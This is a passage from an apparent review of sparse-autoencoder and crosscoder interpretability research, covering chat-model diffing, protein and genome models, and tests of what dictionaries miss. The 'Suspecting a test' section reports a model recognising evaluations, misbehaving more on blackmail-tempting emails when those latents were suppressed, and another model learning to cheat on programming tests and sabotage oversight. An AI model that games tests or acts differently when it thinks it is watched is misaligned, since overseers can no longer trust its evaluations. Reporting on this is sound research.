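$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{m}(i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Here $i$ runs over the sampled inputs. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The researchers applied the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error to tell the two causes apart. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

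Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the largest values across a batch of inputs. This removes the direct penalty on length, and splitting a concept into two latents uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of its chat-only latents passed the test.

To test whether the latents mattered to the chat model's predictions, they added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half.

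Many of the latents responded mainly to the tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the researchers copied the chat model's whole activations at those tokens alone, without a dictionary, the predictions came as close as with the best half of the latents, or slightly closer. Copying shows only where the change is. The latents suggested what it consists of, such as separate responses to harmful instructions and to stereotypes. One latent was active on a complaint about French people but not on a question about building a bomb.

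Researchers already knew that chat training teaches models to refuse such requests, so at most the details of these latents are new. The crosscoder also cannot show whether training created a feature or made an existing one respond to different inputs.

Crosscoders have a clearer advantage when two models have different designs, because direct subtraction doesn't work on activations that use different sets of directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, then uses steering to test latents whose labels suggest a difference in behaviour.

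### Suspecting a test

Developers have begun to use such comparisons before releasing models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, compares the model's internals at different points in training. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, as training went on, SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often, and the model became more aware that it was being tested.

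These latents responded to a set of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the latents, the model mentioned the possibility of a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

Of the system-card comparisons, this is the best candidate for one that flagged something important, but it is weak evidence that a dictionary was necessary. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, so someone reading its answers could have thought to investigate that suspicion. A probe is well suited to doing so, and the same system card has a section on probing for it. The growth of particular latents during training is best graded "new in detail".

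The intervention supports the claim that the latents affect behaviour, but it may have changed more than awareness of tests. Suppressing a latent related to AI safety might make a model behave worse even if the model did not classify the situation as a test.

Similarly, OpenAI's comparison of the model that had learned to cheat on programming tests produced latents for deception and for descriptions of crimes. Strengthening them increased deceptive behaviour and the sabotage of oversight. But the researchers had ranked the latents on prompts written to reveal deception, sabotage and made-up facts, so they already had deception in mind.

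By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Checking for this distinction had become standard by then.

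## Discoveries in protein and genome models

A protein language model reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns by predicting ones that researchers have hidden. A genome model does much the same with the letters of DNA. Nobody has a full list of the patterns that such models might learn, so it is harder for a critic to say that somebody would have thought to look for a particular one than it is with a familiar concept like sarcasm in GPT-4o. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one curated database held about 350 short functional motifs in 2025, and warns that classifiers trained on such collections are biased towards the motifs already in them.

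Researchers also cannot question these models in plain language, and Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* points out that even experts struggle to read DNA directly. Researchers can still study the models' inputs and outputs. For example, *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues, 2025) measures how a model's prediction for one DNA letter depends on the others. When a latent marks a stretch of protein or DNA, a database or a laboratory experiment can show whether the stretch does what the latent's label implies.

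A discovery in a protein or genome model can be new in three ways. It may supply a label that a database lacks but biologists could easily have added. It may be new to biologists. Or it may show something new about how the model computes, even if the biology is well known. These claims need different evidence. An experiment on a protein can show that a predicted binding site is real, but not that the model uses it, and changing a latent inside the model reveals nothing about proteins.

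### Matching latents to known biology

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model with 8 million parameters. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each SAE had 10,240 latents. To label the latents, they compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark the binding sites, domains and other parts of proteins. For each latent and concept, they combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score:

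$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's activating amino acids that carry the label. Recall would normally be the share of labelled amino acids that activate the latent, but many latents respond to only a small part of a domain. One responded to two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so its ordinary recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of domains in which a latent was active at least once, which raised this latent's recall to 1. This is reasonable for finding domains, but the label can then be much broader than what the latent detects.

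A latent or neuron matched a concept if its score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer, covering 15 concepts. Part of the difference comes from the dictionary's size, because it has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. At best, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched. The wider range of concepts is more impressive than the higher count. The comparison did not include a probe that combines all 320 neurons, which would be a stronger baseline than any single neuron.

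Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of the resulting latents responded to particular amino acids, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. In language models, Heap and colleagues had found that automatic label scores often failed to separate trained networks from random ones. Biological annotations seem to be a stricter test than those scores, and the latents that pass it reflect something ESM-2 learned.

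Swiss-Prot concepts fit fewer than a fifth of the latents across all layers. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label a sample of 1,200 latents and predict their activity on other proteins. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the actual values. But Claude worked from Swiss-Prot's records of the proteins, so it could most easily describe latents in terms biologists already use, and a pattern new to biology would be the hardest to describe.

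### Labels missing from databases

Some apparent errors in the latents turned out to be labels missing from Swiss-Prot. One latent responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another latent activated on a peptidase S1 domain that was labelled in InterPro but not in Swiss-Prot.

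These findings were missing from Swiss-Prot, but biologists already knew about them. Simpler tools can also make such findings, since InterPro assigns these labels by comparing sequences with models of known families. The latent did add the motif's position, because InterPro confirms only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein.

A third latent responds to amino acids next to the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and magnesium. Swiss-Prot marks these binding sites in one of the proteins, and Simon and Zou propose equivalent sites in others, which they say still need to be validated. Biologists routinely transfer labels from one protein to its relatives by aligning their sequences, so an alignment might well have suggested the same sites.

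Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search for missing annotations. They compared the latents with more than 20 sources of annotation and checked whether the regions that activate a latent have similar three-dimensional shapes. The method identified at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a classification of protein structures. It also matched at least 8,077 uncharacterised proteins from environmental samples to characterised ones. These results are useful and go well beyond a few hand-picked examples, but finding a missing CATH label shows that a known shape occurs in another protein rather than revealing a new shape.

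### Can latents replace a sequence search?

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, directly compared SAE features with ordinary sequence search. ESMC is a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters, and its published SAE has 16,384 latents. The task was to sort 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reactions they speed up, after training on 3,894 others. BLASTp, a standard search tool, finds the most similar known protein and copies its class.

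| Method | Right class ranked first | Right class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Classifier on latents, top 64 marked as active | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Classifier on latents, with their strengths added | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the enzymes. When it did find one, it gave the right class about 92% of the time. For those 123, the simpler latent classifier had the right class among its top five predictions 62.1% of the time. The latents therefore help most where a sequence search fails, which is where discoveries are most likely.

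However, this result does not show that the dictionary was needed. The classifier is a probe trained on latents from labelled enzymes, and the benchmark does not compare it with a probe trained on the model's ordinary activations. In language models, probes on ordinary activations have usually done at least as well. The latents that best separated the classes also correspond to well-known chemistry, such as the arrangement of amino acids at the active site of many hydrolases.

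The study's largest number is its count of 169,859 candidate enzymes among poorly understood proteins. Hu and colleagues selected these by searching existing domain labels for enzyme-related keywords, not by using the latents, and they present them as targets for future experiments.

### Candidates that may be new to biology

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained linear probes on dictionary latents from ESM-2 to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up. Some of the most predictive latents corresponded to known causes of these properties. Others had no known function, and the researchers offer them as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. The probes were used to select the relevant latents from a dictionary whose units a biologist could inspect.

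*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports a similar mixture for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Latents associated with high melting temperatures marked both known stabilising features and amino acids that nobody had characterised. Those amino acids remain candidate causes of stability until someone changes them and measures the melting temperature again, because an amino acid can be common in stable nanobodies without making them stable.

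Laboratory data has given some support to latents with known meanings. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make large numbers of mutant proteins and measure how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that a protein tends to lose more function when a mutation silences a latent for a known biological concept at more positions. The researchers had not used these measurements to find the pattern, so the result is evidence that the latents track function. But it supports the meanings of latents that already had labels and does not reveal a mechanism that biologists had missed.

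A researcher on another protein study was similarly cautious in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, saying that people could learn new biology from models once the models become much more powerful.

The evidence on how ESM-2 computes is firmer. Collagen, a structural protein, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Simon and Zou found three latents that respond to this pattern and strengthened them at a single glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability three positions later, with a weaker effect at each later repeat. Latents that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. Biologists already knew about the repeat, so the finding adds only detail about how the model works.

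### Viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Goodfire and the Arc Institute, which led the model's development, trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of its 7-billion-parameter version. The usual way of labelling latents works poorly on raw DNA. Mukherjee's *Contrastive feature search* explains the alternative, in which researchers choose a concept, average each latent's activation over DNA with and without that label, and keep the latents with the largest differences.

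This method labels a dictionary efficiently, but a researcher has to supply the concept and the examples, as with a probe. It found latents for genes, the boundaries within them and the shapes of the proteins they encode, all of which biologists already knew about. Some of these latents also marked gene structure in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. The researchers took the correct answers from a comparison with elephant DNA, so ordinary sequence comparison had already found this structure.

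Latent 19,746 responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. The researchers found it using labels from geNomad, an existing virus-detection program. It was also active in regions that geNomad had not marked, some of which contained genes often found in prophages. These may be prophages that geNomad missed, but other mobile stretches of DNA carry similar genes, and the evidence comes from sequence analysis rather than laboratory experiments.

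The latent also responded to CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the spacers, the latent stayed active. The model therefore seems to use the surrounding sequence to predict that viral DNA belongs there, without having to recognise the virus. Biologists already knew where spacers come from, so this finding, too, is about the model. The latent can also mark a stretch whose letters are not viral, which matters if it is used for annotation.

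*LAMBDA* (LeAnn Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the latent finds prophages. (LeAnn Lindsey is not the Lindsey who led the Claude studies.) The test used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages and a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, an older search program | 0.786 |
| Supervised classifier on Evo 2 | 0.680 |
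| ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller genome model with supervised training | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's prophage latent | 0.636 |

The latent performed respectably for a single unit, but it worked well in some genomes and poorly in others. It also scored much lower than the program whose labels researchers had used to help find it.

The LAMBDA team also looked for missing prophages, using supervised classifiers built on several genome models. They found 305 regions outside the published annotations that at least two classifiers agreed on. After examining the genes in each region, they judged 22 to be likely viruses and another 92 to be possible ones. Supervised classifiers can therefore find the same kind of annotation gap as the latent did, though these regions also haven't been confirmed in the laboratory.

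Others who have applied SAEs to genome models make modest claims. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) calls its latents "descriptive candidate associations" because the researchers chose and displayed them using the same data. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes an SAE, describes applying SAEs to genome models as an initial step rather than a validated tool for biological discovery.

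### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes the boldest medical claim. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes these fragments and their methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of them with the disease.

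Goodfire's probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades accurately encodes both the length of a fragment and its methylation, but they could not show which of these the classifier relied on. The researchers then trained an SAE on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers say they had expected the classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier work had linked to Alzheimer's.

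The finding about the model is therefore that its classifier relies mainly on length. This is arguably new in outline, although the researchers recorded what they had expected only afterwards. The dictionary led them to the finding, but the probes had already left two obvious candidates, length and methylation. It would have taken little work to remove the information about each in turn and measure which removal harmed the diagnosis more.

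Goodfire separately tested, without the model, whether fragment length helps to diagnose Alzheimer's. The researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, kept the 11 most consistent of these 2,478 candidates, and trained a simple classifier on them. They tested it on 25 people from another study. The score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

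| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length looks better than methylation, but with only 25 people the intervals overlap considerably. The classifier based on all three kinds of information did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests it does not just detect any brain disease. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths for early detection, so someone could have tried them on Alzheimer's without a dictionary, but Goodfire says nobody had done so systematically.

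If the result holds up, it would be new to medicine and the best example so far of a dictionary leading researchers to a fact about the world. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The researchers acknowledge that fragment length might reflect the disease itself or a difference in how the samples were collected. They have begun testing larger groups of patients but have not yet done the experiments that would establish a biological mechanism.

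## Known concepts and computations that dictionaries missed

A list of what dictionaries have found does not show how much they overlooked, and that determines what it means when a search turns up nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks a model has some kind of mechanism with probability $p$, and that a dictionary would reveal it with probability $r$ if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

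$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

If the probability starts at 50%, finding no such mechanism would lower it to 9% with a dictionary that reveals 90% of them, but only to 43% with one that reveals 25%. Researchers can't measure $r$ directly for unknown mechanisms, so they test dictionaries on concepts they already know a model represents.

### Board squares and names

In 2024 a researcher ran such a test on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model saw only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that its activations encode the board. For each of the 64 squares, a probe can tell whether the square is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. Of these 192 facts, probes detected 180 with a score above 0.9, missing only those about the four central squares. (This is the score used for the Alzheimer's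 classifier, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the tests below use it too.)

An SAE with 1,024 latents matched only 9 of the 180. All nine were for empty squares, which are easier to detect because pieces change sides during a game. Using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights, as readers suggested, raised the count to 33. Meanwhile, another team trained SAEs of several sizes on a more accurate Othello model and got much the same result as the original test.

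The dictionary had learned other things about the board, including a latent that responded when five neighbouring squares in a column all held white pieces. If such runs are common, one latent for the run gives a sparser description than five latents for the individual squares. A researcher reading the dictionary might then learn about patterns of pieces without discovering that the model tracks every square.

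The circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose between two names provides another test, because researchers already knew which information it depends on. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* describes each activation by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. The direction for "the other name is Mary", for instance, is the average activation on sentences where this is true minus the average over all sentences. The researchers then checked whether SAE latents could replace these directions. In the main test, they removed one latent and added another to change one attribute, then compared the model's next word with the word it produced when they patched in a real activation with that change.

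SAEs of the original design did much worse than the averaged directions. Two newer designs, including one that keeps only the $k$ largest values, were competitive, but only when trained on the name sentences. SAEs of the original design trained on general web text did worst. Most published searches also use dictionaries trained on general text. A researcher can instead train a dictionary on one task, but has to choose the task first.

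### Harmful intent and 113 other tasks

The test that most changed opinions was about detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few latents to generalise better than an ordinary probe, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The training set and the 3,850 test prompts both included jailbreaks and harmless requests built around harmful text. The jailbreaks differed between the two sets, and so did the harmless requests, which included asking how many words the text contains in the training set and asking for the text in capitals in the test set.

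The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the test prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set, but about 20 together could. Those latents also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse when the jailbreaks changed. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the ordinary probe.

The researchers suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all, and its latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers had already removed formatting quirks that SAE latents helped them notice.

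A poor result on one task could be bad luck, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. It tests whether adding SAE classifiers improves results for someone who already picks the best of five standard kinds of classifier using validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE was chosen for 14 tasks and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also did not help on average when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on wrongly labelled data, they did no better than an ordinary probe.

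On 19.6% of tasks in part of the study, SAE classifiers that used all the tokens in a text beat standard classifiers that used only the last token. That share fell to 8.7% once the standard classifiers could also use all the tokens.

In one test, however, a latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The test used the many sentences in that dataset whose labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. Unsupervised methods do not learn from human labels, so they cannot copy labelling errors.

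### Concepts from the dictionary's own list

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries detect the concepts named in their own labels. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

| Way of detecting the concept | Average score |
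|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent with the matching published label | 0.695 |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent closed about 90% of the gap between the published SAE labels and the best method. So a suitable latent usually existed, but the published labels often identified the wrong one. Wu and colleagues say the labels were also skewed towards particular words. Counting words did almost as well as the best latents, so the test provides little evidence about abstract concepts.

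A separate test measured steering, where a method has to make the model bring up a concept while still answering the question. Prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and SAEs scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this understated what SAEs can do. They labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags users had put on forum posts, such as "baseball". For several forums, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between latents and tags, so although the result shows that some latents work well, it doesn't show how many tags had a good latent.

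### Four ways to lose a concept

**Splitting** happens when a dictionary divides one concept among several latents. In the Dallas example, one latent that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas. Its connection to law had little to do with naming the capital, but could matter on another prompt. In the name task, an SAE with about 100,000 latents could in principle have a separate latent for every ordered pair of names. It could then describe each sentence with one active latent, without a latent for "Mary" or for the order of the names.

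A narrow latent's label can also be misleading. In the study of 113 tasks, a latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. It did not respond to the French phrase for "living room".

**Absorption** leaves a general latent silent where a more specific one is active. For illustration, suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along two directions, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Dogs are animals, so the activation for a dog contains $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$. The dictionary can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

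| Active latents | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|
| "Animal" with direction $\mathbf{a}$, and "dog" with direction $\mathbf{d}$ | $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$ |
| "Dog" alone, with direction $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ | $\lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

Training favours the second. The "animal" latent still activates on cats and horses, so the examples that activate it most strongly fit its label. But a researcher who saw that it didn't activate on a sentence about a dog might conclude that the model had not detected an animal.

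Trained SAEs can also miss features without merging them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Theory suggests that such features should merge into one latent. None did, but no SAE recovered all the features either. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the closest latent to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The experiment covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings.

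**Rarity** matters because training rewards a dictionary for describing what occurs often. Suppose a concept appears on a share $q$ of tokens with strength $a$, and its direction is at right angles to all the others. Without a latent for it, the average loss is $qa^2$. With one, the best trade-off between accuracy and sparsity reduces the loss by

$$q\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

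and by nothing otherwise. A latent for a concept on one token in 100 is thus worth a thousand times as much as a latent for an equally strong concept on one token in 100,000. In a dictionary with too few latents for everything, the rare concept loses out, however important it is when it appears.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how strongly SAEs can favor common features. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data containing 3,200 features, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature. The most common features were active in about 1 of 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. The best design recovered 43% of the features, far more than the other three, but all four found almost only the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%, though the other three still recovered almost none.

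**The unexplained remainder** is the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues tested whether it matters for detecting harmful intent by training a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on new prompts of a familiar kind, but by 0.048 on prompts from different sources with new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the larger drop to 0.039. A reconstruction can therefore look adequate on familiar data but lack information needed elsewhere.

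### How much newer dictionaries have improved

The study of 113 tasks also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs did slightly better as classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a hierarchy of features and seemed to reduce absorption substantially. But on the artificial data with common and rare features, Matryoshka SAEs were one of three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features.

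Better reconstruction is not a reliable sign of progress. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger artificial test whose features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies, as those of real models are thought to. On this test, SAEs had many of the same problems as on language models, including poor performance as classifiers. One newer design reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. The researchers also argue that existing tests on language models are too noisy to show whether one design is better than another.

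Newer designs have closed the gap in particular cases, such as the name task, and better labels have closed much of it for concepts that already have a latent. But the 2026 tests do not show that dictionaries now recover most of what a model represents.

### Computations that attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the best-known success rate for computations, but it is a judgment about those prompts, not a measured share of the model's mechanisms. They say that even in the successful cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also think the method would very likely miss an important safety-related computation, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

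The most obvious gap is attention, since the graphs take its patterns as given. In the name task, the main thing to explain is why the last group of heads attended to "Mary" and not to "John". A graph with fixed attention could show "Mary" reaching the end of the sentence without explaining why. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation and calls it critical for tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to.

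One way to reduce the problem is to retrain the model to use less attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The retrained model's graphs needed 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the original model's to account for 90% of the influence between latents. This makes them much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

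Long prompts are difficult because they produce large graphs. If each token adds about the same number of active latents, doubling the length of a prompt doubles the number of nodes and roughly quadruples the possible edges. Pruning helps, but the pruned graph can still be too large to understand. In the 2026 study, one circuit from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 347 nodes and 8,923 edges, which the researchers say may be more than a person can interpret.

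Explaining why something did not happen is also hard, because a graph contains only the latents that were active and omits any that were suppressed. To see why a model did not refuse a request, a researcher has to know which latents would have caused a refusal. Comparing the prompt with a similar one that the model does refuse can reveal these latents, as the comparison of the two Michaels did, but the researcher must first suspect that the model could have refused.

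Error nodes leave a further gap, and its size varies a lot within a model. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to models that generate images. Other latents accounted for 84% of the input to latents that process text, but for 46% of the input to latents that process the image, where error nodes accounted for 30%. Even a graph that accounts for most of the influence on an answer could omit the step that makes the answer right. Lindsey and colleagues found that many of the latents active on a typical prompt do something obvious. In a sum, for instance, many merely represent that the text is about numbers.

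### Is detection the wrong test?

Some researchers think that tests of known concepts provide little evidence about whether dictionaries can make discoveries. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. In Marks's view, the harmful-intent experiment tested a general question about interpretability, which is whether a classifier works better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts. Marks saw no strong reason to expect that it would.

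A reader of the DeepMind post argued that the people who write a dataset decide what counts as harmful, and the model may use a slightly different concept. A probe will fit the dataset's definition, while a good dictionary should find the model's. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people label the prompt.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for important tasks such as detecting harmful intent. Doing slightly worse than a probe would have been acceptable, but the large gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE failed to learn it. The experiment was also only one reason the team changed its mind. Other attempts to put SAEs to practical use had failed, and problems such as absorption had accumulated.

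A dictionary that does worse than a probe can still be useful for discovery, but this defence is weaker for the Othello and name tests, where researchers had evidence that the model uses the information being tested. A dictionary that misses the contents of an Othello square has a real gap, even if it has found other patterns on the board.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Marks was content to treat SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering, with clusters loosely linked to the model's mechanisms. Another commenter on the DeepMind side also compared SAEs to clustering, and thought they could still suggest hypotheses, though not necessarily better ones than methods that need fewer resources. If dictionaries are a form of clustering, they can lead to real discoveries, but a missing cluster is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding concept or computation.

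### From known concepts to unknown ones

The miss rate on known concepts may overstate how badly dictionaries would do at finding unknown ones. Some test concepts, possibly including harmful intent, may not be units that the model uses, so their absence from a dictionary would not be a flaw in it. The tests also require more accuracy than discovery does, as Peng and colleagues argued. Finally, a detection test checks for one particular concept, while an open search succeeds if it finds anything important.

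There are equally good reasons to think that dictionaries miss a larger share of unknown concepts than of known ones. Researchers test concepts that they can name and find examples of. These tend to be common, and SAEs recover common features best. *AxBench* took its concepts from the dictionary's own labels, so it could not include any that the dictionary lacked entirely. In several tests, researchers also used labelled examples to pick the best latent. Someone looking for an unknown concept has no such examples and must rely on the latents' labels. In *AxBench*, picking latents by their labels scored 0.695, compared with 0.917 when using labelled examples.

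With artificial data, researchers don't have to choose which concepts to test because they know every feature, but they have to guess how closely the data resembles a real model. Tests on real models would be more useful if they reported the miss rate separately for common and rare concepts. If the rate rose steadily as concepts became rarer, researchers could at least estimate how often a dictionary misses concepts too rare for anyone to have thought of testing.
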